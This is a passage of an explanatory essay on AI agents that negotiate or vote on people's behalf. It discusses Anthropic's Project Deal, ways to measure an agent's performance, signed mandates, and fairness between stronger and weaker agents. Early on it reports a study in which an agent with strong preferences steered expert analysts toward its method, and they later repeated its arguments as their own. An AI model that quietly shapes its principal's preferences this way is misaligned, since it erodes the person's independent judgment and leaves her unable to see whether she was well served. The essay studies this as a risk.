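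The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Analysts who had already stated a view switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When asked later to explain their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

The researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, so ordinary use might have a smaller effect. Analysts who worked with the agent were also faster and made fewer serious mistakes. But they were experts working in their own field. A constituent who reads her agent's account of why the clinic had to wait is in a weaker position, and may come to think she had wanted it to wait all along. The same problem arises when the agent only advises and the principal makes every decision, because she may still choose what the agent prefers.

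A principal can also be pleased with a bad result because she doesn't know what else was possible. Suppose the council passes all three bills, which is worth 1 to A. Her clinic opens and she is delighted with her agent. But A could have joined with B or with C alone and scored 3. A better measure of her agent's work is the share of the available gain that it won for her:

(value of the deal − value of the fallback) ÷ (value of the best deal the others would have accepted − value of the fallback).

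Here that is (1 − 0) ÷ (3 − 0), or one third. A has to give the values herself before the talks begin, so that the agent cannot influence them. She should also give them twice, some days apart, to show how consistent they are.

This measure tests only how well the agent served A, so an evaluator would have to report the effect on everybody else separately.

When nobody can calculate the best available deal, an evaluator can rerun the negotiation with a different agent representing A. One replacement could use a stronger model with the same interview, and another the same model with a stranger's interview. A would then rank the results without knowing which agent had produced them and before reading any of the agents' explanations. If she cannot tell her own agent's deals from those of the agent with the stranger's interview, her interview added nothing. A could also negotiate for herself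 in one of the reruns, to show whether delegating got her a worse deal. In Project Deal, which used a similar design, people ranked the results of four markets, but every agent worked from its own owner's interview.

### Rules for agents that represent people

In its April report on Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that there are not yet policy and legal frameworks for agents that make deals on people's behalf. In October 2026, NDTV Profit relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes. The report relies on two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, and the company declined to comment.

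According to this report, Anthropic is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things. It is also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how it can judge another agent's reliability without becoming more and more suspicious. In trust experiments by Sarker and colleagues, some agents lost trust in honest parties that had only bargained hard, which shows why judging reliability is difficult.

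One proposal is to give each agent a digitally signed document that states its user's instructions and aims and the rules the agent must follow. The other party's agent could check the signature to confirm that the user had authorised the agent it was dealing with. The signature would also help the user in a later dispute, because any change made to the document after signing could be detected.

But A would not want B to read the whole document. If B learns that she will accept any package worth at least 1, B has no reason to offer her more. The mandate would need a public part listing the issues the agent may settle, and a private part with her priorities and threshold. A signature also cannot show that the instructions express what A wants, which depends on the interview, or that the agent followed them, which depends on logs and checks in code.

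The comparison with lawyers is imperfect because a law firm would normally see a conflict of interest in representing both sides of a dispute, whereas Claude represented both sides of every deal in Anthropic's markets. Also, if a norm of fair outcomes requires A's agent to turn down a trade because C would lose too much, the agent no longer serves only A. That may be a good rule for a legislature, but the company that trains the model, which neither A nor C elected, would then be deciding how much C's loss counts.

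### Who gets the better agent

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large prompt-writing competition and is now at Harvard Business School, argues in NDTV Profit's report that bargaining agents could help people who have never had anyone to negotiate for them. A tenants' group that cannot afford a lobbyist, for example, might have an agent that reads every amendment and is available whenever a committee wants to talk. But Vaccaro also warns that if mainly wealthier people and organisations have the most advanced systems, their existing advantage could grow.

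In a market, a person with a weaker agent can get a worse price and still benefit from the deal. The owner of the broken bicycle got $27 less with Haiku than with Opus, but she still got $38 for something she no longer wanted. On average, the weaker model cost the person using it about an eighth of an item's price, and many people would accept that to avoid haggling.

A small advantage in skill can matter more in a vote, because it can decide who is in the majority. In the council, A scores 3 whether she pairs her clinic with B's bridge or with C's school. If B's agent is slightly quicker or more persuasive than C's, A will choose the bridge, and C will get −4 instead of 3, a loss of 7 points that having an agent did not prevent.

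A legislature could reduce this risk by giving every member the same model. It would also have to give them equally good interviews, since *Agentic Interactions* suggests that otherwise the members who write the best instructions would keep an advantage. Where members bring their own agents, the legislature could at least publish which model each agent uses. The survey in Project Deal suggests that constituents are unlikely to work this out from the results.
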